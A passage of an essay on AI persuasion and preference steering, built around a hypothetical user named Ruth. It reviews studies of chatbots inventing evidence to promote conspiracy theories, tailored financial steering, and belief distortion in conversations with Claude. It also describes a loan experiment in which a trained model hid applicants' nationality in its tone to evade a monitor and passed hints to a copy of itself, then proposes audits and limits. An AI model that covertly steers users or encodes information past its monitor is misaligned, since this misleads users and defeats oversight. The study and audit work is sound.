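Most of these effects faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect on policy views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. When participants in the charity experiment made a new donation decision about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect. An opinion that fades can still have lasting results if the person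 acts on it first, as Ruth would by signing a lease.

### Arguing for the truth and against it

The most attractive use of this ability is to correct mistakes. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with a chatbot that argued against it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) summarizes the result as a fall in belief of about 20% that lasted two months. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) studies theories that are still developing.

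These conversations are a good example of what defenders of process endorsement have in mind. People encounter evidence relevant to a belief they hold, and the belief becomes more accurate. Most would probably have said beforehand that they wanted to be corrected if they were wrong.

But the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9,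 even though fact-checking classed about nine in ten of the theories as false.

One participant was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The participant's confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims.

The third experiment tested something like Bob's list of permitted channels, which let the system show him any article as long as it was true. The researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It was about as effective as before when it argued against a theory, but when it argued for one it raised belief by only 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to support the theory, it did not, often because it ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Even when it did support the theory,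 its effect was only 64% as large as before.

Requiring the chatbot to be truthful therefore reduced the steering considerably but did not eliminate it. Some of the remaining effect may have come from errors, since about 6% of the model's claims for the theories were still false. But the researchers also found that conversations with few false claims could mislead people. In the first two experiments, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. The chatbot could emphasize suggestive facts, leave out their context or place them side by side so that they seemed to support a false conclusion. These results with real readers match what the simulations of selective evidence predicted.

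The truth rule would probably protect Ruth less than it protected these participants. It works best when the conclusion is false, because a model limited to accurate claims soon runs out of good arguments for it. Ruth is deciding whether to move or stay, and plenty of accurate facts support either choice.

Developers can affect how readily a model promotes falsehoods. In a fourth experiment, the researchers told four newer models that they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied, and raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory it was meant to promote, and belief fell by 14 points.

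The results also show some signs of an advantage for truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. After a correction, people in that experiment believed the theory less than they had at the start, although the correction came immediately and from a chatbot that went through the false claims. People were also more careful about what they would say in public. The share willing to post in support of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it. Hearing the case for it produced much smaller increases, which were not statistically clear for any model.

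### Whether people notice the steering

The evidence that people can tell when a system is steering them is weak. If they could tell, they could withdraw their endorsement or at least discount what they heard. In the 2026 experiments on policy, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether the other party had lied or made things up. Their answers had almost no relation to the share of its claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones.

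Costello and colleagues found that people did not rate a chatbot promoting a conspiracy theory as more biased than one arguing against it. In the first two experiments, people also said that the chatbot promoting the theory made better arguments and gave them more new information. When all four experiments were combined, people rated the debunking chatbot slightly better overall, so it is unclear which kind they prefer. Neither result suggests that participants could reliably tell when they were being misled.

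Participants in these experiments often had to detect falsehoods. Rahman and colleagues studied a subtler kind of steering, in which the facts stay the same and the system changes how it connects them to the person's life. They asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers had chosen the companies so that a reasonable investor could defend any order. A chatbot then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, presenting it as its own judgement, and participants ranked the companies again.

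For half the participants, the chatbot tied every reply to facts about their lives and values, such as their job, age or income. For the other half, it used the same information about the companies and argued in the same sequence, but did not tailor its replies. In the tailored group, 59% of people changed their ranking, compared with 35% in the other group. The tailored group also moved further towards the chatbot's ranking.

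Participants then rated the chatbot on seven qualities:

- the quality of its responses;
- whether its advice was right;
- its intelligence;
- its likeability;
- how far they trusted its performance;
- how far they trusted it morally;
- whether they would return to it.

The tailoring made no detectable difference to any of these, though this was less certain for likeability. It did make people feel more influenced, raising that rating from 4.5 to 5.2 out of 7, and they noticed that the chatbot was using information about them. A company that judged this chatbot by its ratings would have missed the change in decisions, although asking people whether they felt influenced would have revealed some of it.

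People can feel influenced without objecting to it. A good financial adviser also relates her advice to a client's age and income, and clients who change their minds as a result may be right to do so. No ranking was correct, so the experiment cannot show that anyone decided badly. It seems objectionable, however, that the researchers had picked the conclusion before the chatbot knew anything about the person, and that participants did not learn this until afterwards.

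The size of the effect should also be treated with caution. The decisions were hypothetical, and participants made them straight after the conversation. Tailoring changed how people ranked the companies but had no detectable effect on how likely they said they were to invest. In the much larger political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added only about 0.4 points to the effect on opinions. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the type of decision may explain some of the disagreement in earlier research, because a person's circumstances sometimes bear directly on the choice. They do for investments, and also for Ruth's choice. If an assistant wrote that a woman of her age whose job no longer depended on the city could afford a house by the sea, she would see that it was using information about her, and she might be grateful.

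People may resist more if they suspect a system of taking sides. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT argued for the consensus among academic economists on questions that the public often gets wrong. It was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. Because ChatGPT was defending an expert consensus and had been told not to invent evidence, suspicion made people less open to a correction that was probably accurate. Suspicion can therefore reduce a system's influence without helping people tell good influence from bad.

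### How users rate conversations outside the laboratory

Participants in an experiment have little reason to complain about a chatbot they will never use again. *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and two outside research groups, examined ordinary use instead. It used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a user might ask whether her partner was abusive and accept the verdict without thinking it through, or send her family a message exactly as Claude had written it.

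Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Users had often asked for the help that put them at risk. For instance, those who received moral verdicts had nearly always asked for them, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom disputed the answers.

The researchers also examined conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

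Conversations with signs that Claude had actually distorted someone's value judgements or actions received much lower ratings. These ratings may not show that people generally object when a system interferes with what they value, because the classifiers often recognized such cases by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are likely to give it a thumbs down. For example, some users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Someone who didn't mind that her values had changed would have expressed no such regret.

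These ratings are also limited because only some users leave them, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. They are a poor basis for deciding whether influence was acceptable, since Carroll and colleagues' contented Alice would have given her assistant a thumbs up too. The researchers also tested a model that Anthropic uses to score replies in training. On prompts written to invite this kind of distortion, selecting the replies it scored highest did not much change how common distorting replies were.

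### Beliefs, choices and values

The studies measured different things, which matters here because process endorsement concerns changes in what people want. The table shows what each study measured and when.

| Study | What they measured | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Agreement with policy statements | Immediately, and after one month in one experiment |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Agreement with policy statements; gifts from a £1 bonus | Immediately, and again after 5–10 months for policy or about 4.5 months for gifts |
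| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory; willingness to post about it | Immediately |
| Rahman and colleagues | Ranking of three companies; ratings of the chatbot | Immediately |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Signs of distortion in conversations; users' thumbs up or down | During or after ordinary use |

Agreement with a policy is harder to classify as a belief or a preference than acceptance of a conspiracy theory, which is plainly a belief. Someone may come to support a new tax because she has learned what it would pay for, without any change in what she cares about. The extra gifts to charity may have a similar explanation, because the AI told people what their money would achieve. Costello and colleagues also cite experiments in which chatbots changed people's support for presidential candidates. That is closer to a change in preference, but a voter can switch candidates after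 learning about their policies without changing what she wants from a government.

The experiments show that chatbots can use evidence and argument to change beliefs and some choices, and that they can move beliefs towards falsehood as well as truth. They do not show a lasting change in basic values like Ruth's when she stopped caring about the theatre. The effects declined sharply after five to ten months, which gives some reason to doubt that one conversation could produce such a change.

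It gives much less reason to doubt that four months could. Participants in the experiments usually talked for about ten to fifteen minutes to a chatbot they had no history with. Ruth's assistant could return to a subject before the effect of the first conversation had worn off, and it could suggest that she spend a fortnight by the sea as well as read an essay about one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk to these systems.

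Participants also did not endorse a process in the way Ruth did. They agreed to take part in a study, and the researchers chose the position the chatbot would defend. A closer test would recruit people who had a question about their own lives and let them describe how an assistant should choose material for them. Researchers would then give some of them an assistant that followed the description and others one that used the same channels but favoured a particular answer. Before the process began and again long after it ended, researchers would need to ask participants what they cared about.

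Such an experiment would be hard to justify, because researchers who deliberately weakened someone's attachment to her career or her city might not be able to restore it, even if they explained afterwards what they had done. Costello and colleagues, by contrast, could correct the false claims about conspiracy theories before their participants left.

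## Limits on the system, and checks that they hold

Researchers would find it hard to justify weakening people's attachments on purpose, but a system already in use might do so without anyone planning it. A developer can reduce this risk by limiting what the system gains, what it chooses and how long it runs, and an outsider can test whether the limits work. The table lists four limits in a sensible order for building them, since each addresses some steering that the earlier ones allow.

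| Limit | What it blocks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The system earns nothing from what Ruth comes to want | Changing her because the change scores well, as in Bob's conversion | The system has no reason to help her acquire a taste she hopes to acquire |
| People with opposing views vet the material | Evidence picked to favour one answer | Slower, more expensive and less personal advice |
| The schedule is fixed before the process starts | A convenient order, a convenient day to stop or a convenient moment to ask | The process may end too soon or run on after she has learned enough |
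| Certain results stop the process | Losses that she would not accept without thinking again | She has to foresee some outcomes, and false alarms interrupt her |

### Removing the reward for changing her

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if nobody can easily say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. They give a person's political beliefs as an example. They propose a path-specific objective, which gives the system credit only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part, rather than trying to write a better score for that part. When the system evaluates an action, it calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action.

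In one illustration, an agent scores by reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

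In Bob's case, the delicate part is his cognitive state. If the system must use ordinary Bob's scores for every step, it gains nothing by converting him, but it could still convert him by accident. If the ice-cream agent knocks the person into the river by mistake, it takes the short path, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as a sensible response to changed circumstances. The simplest version of their method starts each calculation from the present state, so a system that converted Bob by accident would switch to converted Bob's scores and keep him converted.

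The method suits process endorsement because it lets preferences change. The nurse's essay may change what Ruth wants, but the assistant gets no credit for the change. However, an assistant built this way would be a poor wine teacher, because it would get no credit when a student came to appreciate wine. The student could partly make up for this by asking to learn a skill that a developer can score separately, such as telling two grape varieties apart.

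Removing the incentive does not guarantee a good result. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The path-specific versions slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, and they did so without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The researchers therefore add a condition called stability, which means that unintended side effects are unlikely to be bad. They think political preferences might be stable because they already withstand pressure from many sides. Ruth had the same assistant for four months and few competing influences, so her preferences may have been less stable.

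The calculation also requires an estimate of how Ruth would have developed under the default. Experiments alone cannot generally supply this beyond a single step, so an engineer needs a simulation or further assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues' remedy for riggable learning, which Farquhar and colleagues treat as a special case of their own method, has the same problem.

A different way to remove the incentive is to stop the system from planning so far ahead. Converting Bob pays because ordinary training credits an action with the rewards that come later, which can make an early loss worthwhile. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", which scores each action as

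immediate reward + a supervisor's approval.

The supervisor judges how useful the action looks for the future without seeing what it leads to. The system can still carry out long plans if the supervisor understands the purpose of each step.

In one of their experiments, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh woman and doubtfully for an English one, and the monitor did not detect this. Under the new method, the model did not learn to do this, and it scored about as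 well as possible without knowing the nationality.

The trick came back when approval depended on results. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the copy's success determined the approval, so the model being trained gained by slipping hints to the copy. A reviewer should therefore approve the items from Ruth's assistant each week for accuracy and relevance, without learning whether earlier ones made Ruth keener to move. The reviewer should be someone other than Ruth, because her standards for approving may change along with her wants, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that their method leaves an incentive to win over whoever gives the approval.

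The method does not stop harm that takes only a single step, such as flattery. An assistant rewarded for Ruth's eagerness to move would still pick the sunny weekend, because it makes her more eager at once. Both the immediate reward and the approval must therefore not depend on what she comes to want. The reviewer should also approve only as much as they can judge well at one time. They could probably assess five essays a week, but they might miss the effect of the order of a four-month reading list.

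Farquhar and colleagues accept that the method may reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. A human supervisor would probably not have approved it. Ruth might likewise miss an odd suggestion that would have helped her. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, because people can still detect and correct most of the tricks these systems learn. This reasoning seems weaker for gradual changes in what people want, since few developers are looking for them.

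### Letting opposing sides vet the material

A reviewer with no financial interest may still be biased, for example by a love of the sea. The deliberative polls developed by the political scientist James Fishkin offer one possible way to deal with such bias. The organizers recruit a random sample of citizens and ask for their opinions on an issue. The citizens then read briefing material, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, question experts and answer the original questions again. Advocates of opposing positions vet the briefing material beforehand, so no single side decides what the citizens read.

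A developer could copy this by asking three groups to check a pool of essays: people who left the city happily, people who came back, and people who would never leave. The car salesman and the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's examples would lose their advantage if their opponents had an equal say in designing the evidence.

But participants in a deliberative poll all receive the same briefing, whereas Ruth's assistant picks her essays from the pool. Suppose the checkers approve 60 essays, 30 leaning each way, and she will read 20. The assistant could send her 20 approved essays that all favour the coast. The checkers must therefore approve how the assistant chooses essays as well as the pool itself. For example, the assistant might find the essays that address one of Ruth's questions and then choose among them at random.

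Vetting by opponents has its own weaknesses. People who disagree about the coast may all overlook the suburbs. If each side can veto essays, both may remove the ones that embarrass them, so letting an objector attach a reply instead would be better. The pool should also include figures on how common each experience is, since giving each side equal space can mislead.

A company could assemble panels for decisions that many users ask about, such as whether to move, change career or have children, and reuse each panel for thousands of people. It could not do this for every question, so for rarer ones Ruth would have to rely on the selection rule and on sources the assistant did not choose.

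### Fixing the schedule

In the example with a sunny weekend, a wet weekend and a friend's talk that doubles Ruth's distance from the middle, the assistant could leave her at 3, 5 or 7 by choosing the order. If it had to shuffle the three, she would end at 5 in four of the six possible orders, at 7 in one and at 3 in one. Her average would be 5, so the assistant could no longer use the order to steer her. She would still have a one in six chance of leaning towards the coast because of the shuffle.

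Some material only makes sense in sequence, such as an argument that relies on figures from an earlier essay. The developer could keep such items together and shuffle the groups.

A fixed end date keeps the assistant from choosing a convenient day to stop, but it may also cut Ruth off just as she is making progress. She should be able to start a new period if she wants one, but she should decide after a pause, and the assistant should not propose it.

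Pauses give passing moods time to fade, which matters because people's answers vary even when nobody is influencing them. *Moral Change or Noise?* reports a study in which 404 people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They saw the same six pairs repeatedly, mixed in with many others, over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, they departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

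If Ruth has a 10% chance of giving an answer that is not her usual one, asking her on three separate days and taking the majority would reduce the chance of a misleading result to

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or about 3%. If the chance is 20%, as it might be for a hard choice, the same precaution reduces it to about 10%. The calculation assumes that her departures on different days are independent, which is a reason to spread the days out. It makes sense to require this for permission to continue. A request to stop should take effect the first time she makes it.

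Ruth also needs to be able to leave without losing much. If stopping meant giving up her notes and the phone numbers of people she had met, she might continue just to keep them. An outside reviewer, perhaps a friend from before the process began, should have access to the whole record, including the essays the assistant considered but did not send. The record would reveal a good deal about her private life, so some people would reasonably choose a professional reviewer or have none.

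### Ruling out some results

Even with all these limits, Ruth could end up with a preference that she would have hated. For example, honest essays in a random order can end a love of the theatre. She can guard against this by naming some results to rule out in advance, as in the list of excluded results in the assistant's description.

Listing the wants she rules out would partly return Ruth to endorsing outcomes, and her judgement of those wants may be as ignorant as any other she makes in the first week.

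If a result is something she might sensibly change her mind about, such as losing interest in the theatre, it should only pause the process. If she loses the ability to reconsider at all, as Weimer's addict Beth did, asking for her approval is pointless, and the process should end whatever she says. A developer could set limits of this second kind for all users, and might include losing contact with everyone except the assistant.

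The assistant should not measure these results itself or be rewarded for avoiding them. If it were rewarded as long as Ruth still liked the theatre, it would have an incentive to keep her fond of it or to ask her about it on good evenings. Someone else should measure the results and stop the process when they pass the limit.

Unstable answers will also trigger false alarms. If each monthly reading has a 10% chance of wrongly showing that Ruth has lost interest, the chance of at least one false alarm in four months is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Requiring two bad readings in a row reduces this to about 3%, but could delay the response to a real loss of interest by a month.

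### Limiting how far preferences move

Kanwal and Tran propose governing the course of people's preferences directly. In their scheme, a system tries to improve a person's well-being as best it can estimate it, but only within several constraints. One of these limits influence. The developer picks a baseline, such as how people's preferences would develop with minimal intervention or with a human tutor, and measures the distance between the average preferences under the system and under the baseline:

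Δ(t) = d(average θ at time t with the system, average θ at time t with the baseline).

The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must stay within a budget B, and Δ(t) must never exceed a maximum δ.

In Kanwal and Tran's formula, δ caps the distance from the baseline at every moment, although they describe it as a limit on how fast the system may change people. If δ is one point on Ruth's ten-point scale, the assistant may never move people more than one point from the baseline on average, even over ten years. To limit speed, the formula would have to restrict how much Δ grows from one moment to the next.

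A change also uses more of the budget the longer it lasts. With monthly measurements, a one-point change that lasts five months uses as much as a five-point change that lasts one month. This is reasonable if lasting changes are more worrying, but someone who wants to learn to love jazz hopes the change will last.

The use of averages is a more serious flaw. The assistant that stopped whenever a user was three steps closer to leaving steered most users without moving their average. Δ at the end would therefore be zero, and the final reading would use none of the budget. A better version would compare the full range of results under the system with the full range under the baseline.

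Another of their constraints requires that factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences do not increase on average. This would rule out sending Ruth only the five favourable studies out of ten, if doing so misled her. A third constraint, which limits conflict among a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values, seems easier to abuse. Alice now eats badly without guilt, so she has less inner conflict than when she was struggling to eat well, and her assistant would satisfy the constraint.

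Process endorsement and limits on distance catch different failures. A large change might come from honest reading that Ruth asked for, and a small one from manipulation. Kanwal and Tran do not specify the baseline, the measure of distance or the sizes of the limits, so someone would have to choose these for Ruth or with her. In her case, distance would probably work best as an alarm. If users of one assistant moved much further than users of another that followed the same written rule, a reviewer would have good reason to check what the first assistant had been sending.

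### Auditing with a reversed goal

Nobody can tell from Ruth's history alone whether the assistant steered her, because nobody knows what she would have wanted after four months with a different one. An auditor can find out more by comparing large groups. In an invented example, 1,200 volunteers who are unsure about leaving their city are randomly assigned to three assistants, 400 to each. All three assistants use the same channels and draw on the same pool of true essays. The first chooses at random among the essays that are accurate and relevant. The second is the deployed system, which its developer describes as impartial. The third is a copy of the deployed system, trained to favour the opposite of any answer the original favours.

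| Assistant | Favour moving at the end | Difference from neutral selection | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral selection | 200 of 400 (50%) | | |
| Deployed system | 248 of 400 (62%) | 12 points higher | about 5 to 19 points higher |
| Deployed system with its goal reversed | 156 of 400 (39%) | 11 points lower | about 4 to 18 points lower |

The interval gives the range of true differences that fit the results reasonably well. It comes from the standard formula for two proportions:

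0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/400 + 0.50 × 0.50/400) = 0.12 ± 0.068.

Because the auditor assigned people at random, the 12-point gap is good evidence that the deployed system leads more people to favour moving than neutral selection does. The gap does not show that anyone intended this, or that the extra people are wrong to favour moving. The system might be better than chance at finding helpful essays, and better information might favour the coast.

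The reversed system helps to test that explanation. It uses the same channels and the same pool as the deployed system but ends 23 points lower, with an interval of about 16 to 30, so the answer people reach depends heavily on the system's goal. If the reversed system had also ended at 62%, the auditor would suspect something the two systems shared, such as more readable essays, and the goal would be a less likely cause. If the deployed system had matched neutral selection at 50% while the reversed one still ended at 39%, the auditor would have evidence that the technology could steer people, but not that the deployed version was doing so.

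A small audit can miss a sizable difference between groups. With 400 people per group, an audit that found no difference could still be consistent with a true gap of almost 7 percentage points in either direction. The auditor would need nearly 1,600 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

The reversed system also raises an ethical problem because it deliberately steers what participants care about. The auditor could tell them beforehand that some versions favour an answer, run the test for two weeks instead of four months, and use a question that matters less, such as which hobby to take up. These precautions make the audit easier to justify, but people who know they may be steered are probably more careful than ordinary users, and two weeks may be too short for the changes that matter most.

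### Looking beyond the average

The 62% could come about in very different ways. The deployed system might have made everyone slightly more likely to favour moving. Or it might have had no effect on 300 of the 400 people, 150 of whom favoured moving, and persuaded 98 of the other 100, who had all recently been bereaved. Both cases give 248 people in favour, but the second is much more troubling because it suggests that the system has learned to influence people when they are least able to resist.

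An auditor should therefore report the results for different kinds of people and show how strongly each person leans. If half the users favour moving, it might be because nearly everyone is undecided, or because half are desperate to go and half would never consider it. The auditor should also ask about things with no obvious connection to the decision. A questionnaire about moving would have missed Ruth's loss of interest in her career and the theatre.

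Unstable answers complicate all these measurements. If people have a 10% chance of departing from their usual answer each time, then 18% will give different answers on two occasions even if nothing influenced them, or 72 people in a group of 400. An auditor who attributed every change of answer during the four months to the assistant would greatly exaggerate its effect.

The comparison between groups has the opposite problem. If s is the share of people whose usual answer is to move, the auditor will observe

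0.9s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.1 + 0.8s.

An observed 62% then corresponds to a true share of 65%, and an observed 50% to a true share of 50%, so random departures would have made a 15-point effect look like a 12-point one.

The auditor needs another group who get no assistant and answer the same questions on the same days. Their answers would show how much people change because of noise, rising rents or the arrival of summer. Comparing them with the neutral group would show the effect of the reading. The figures from *Moral Change or Noise?* cannot replace this group, because they come from two weeks of decisions about which strangers should get kidneys, and people may be more or less consistent about their own lives over four months. The study also found changes other than noise, as some participants seemed to simplify how they decided, considering fewer features of the patients as the sessions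 went on. Asking people for their reasons as well as their answers would help distinguish a considered change from a slip.

### Testing the process as well as the result

An audit of results can show that a system influences people without showing how. Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro measures the effect and the method separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines process harm as the harm of undermining a person's ability to reason, which occurs whether or not the manipulation succeeds. Outcome harm occurs if the system leads her to a belief or action that is bad for her. An assistant could cause either harm without the other, so someone who has endorsed only a process has grounds to complain about process harm even if she is happy with the result.

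Their nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, who considered questions about public policy, investments or food supplements. One version of the model was told to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative techniques. Another had the hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and was told not to deceive. A comparison group read a set of cards instead.

To measure the process, the researchers had another language model look for eight techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions did not differ detectably in how far they moved people on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the model's favour, and disparaging other people with more. These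 correlations do not show what each technique caused, but they suggest that counting techniques predicts influence poorly.

The cards also favoured one side, so the studies compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading. An auditor who wanted to measure the full effect of steering would also need a neutral group. On supplements, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing leanings, perhaps because the cards were unusually convincing. Akbulut and colleagues also found that results in one country or subject were a poor predictor of results in another, so a company that tested its assistant on investments in Britain would learn little about its effect on people in India who were thinking of moving house.

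None of the eight techniques covers what happened in Ruth's sixth week. The nurse's essay contains no false promise and no appeal to guilt, and a system could choose every essay for its effect on Ruth without using any of the techniques. The loan experiment suggests a better test. Besides reading what the model wrote, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application and checked whether the decisions got worse. The conventionally trained model's decisions did get worse, which showed that it was using nationality even though the monitor had found no mention of it.

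An auditor could give Ruth's assistant two copies of her record that differ only in how readily stories about the sea have moved her. Under the rule she endorsed, the assistant should choose the same essays for both copies, apart from differences due to chance. If it chooses more stories about the sea for the copy in which they move her more readily, it is using information that the rule forbids, whatever reasons it gives for its choices. This test needs no human participants, so the auditor can repeat it thousands of times, but it can only detect the use of information that the auditor thinks to vary.

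### Telling her how it was done

As a last check, after the process ends and before Ruth signs a lease, someone should tell her how the assistant chose her material, show her some of what it left out, and ask whether she still endorses what happened. She probably won't mind if the assistant chose the nurse's essay for its quality, but if it chose the essay to make her want to move, she may feel tricked even if she still wants to go.

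Someone other than the company should choose the wording. "We sent you essays that had made similar readers keener to move" and "We sent you essays that had helped similar readers make up their minds" might both be accurate, but readers would probably answer them differently. An auditor could try each wording on a different group to see how much it changes the answers.

An objection from Ruth would be strong evidence that the assistant went beyond what she had endorsed, but not conclusive, since a miserable week by the sea could also prompt one. Her approval would be weaker evidence, because the process may have changed the standards she uses to judge it. Research that Kanwal and Tran review also shows that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. Ruth's preferences were, so having decided to move could make her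 more forgiving about how she reached the decision.

Comparing groups can show how much weight her approval deserves. Suppose an auditor tells three groups of 100 people about the same rule, which is to choose essays that make readers keener to move. The rule is rejected by 70 of those who have not yet begun, 66 of those who have spent four months with the neutral assistant, and only 35 of those whom the rule steered. Four months of reading about the subject has made little difference, so the third group's approval probably owes a good deal to the steering or to having made a choice they want to defend. If the neutral group's figure had also fallen to 35, a better explanation would be that people who know more about moving worry less about how an assistant picks their essays.

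These comparisons concern groups, and Ruth may be one of the people who would have accepted the rule all along. If someone had asked her in the first week whether she would let the assistant choose essays for their effect on her, she could look back at her answer. An assistant that records such answers before it starts lets her check later whether she still agrees with them.
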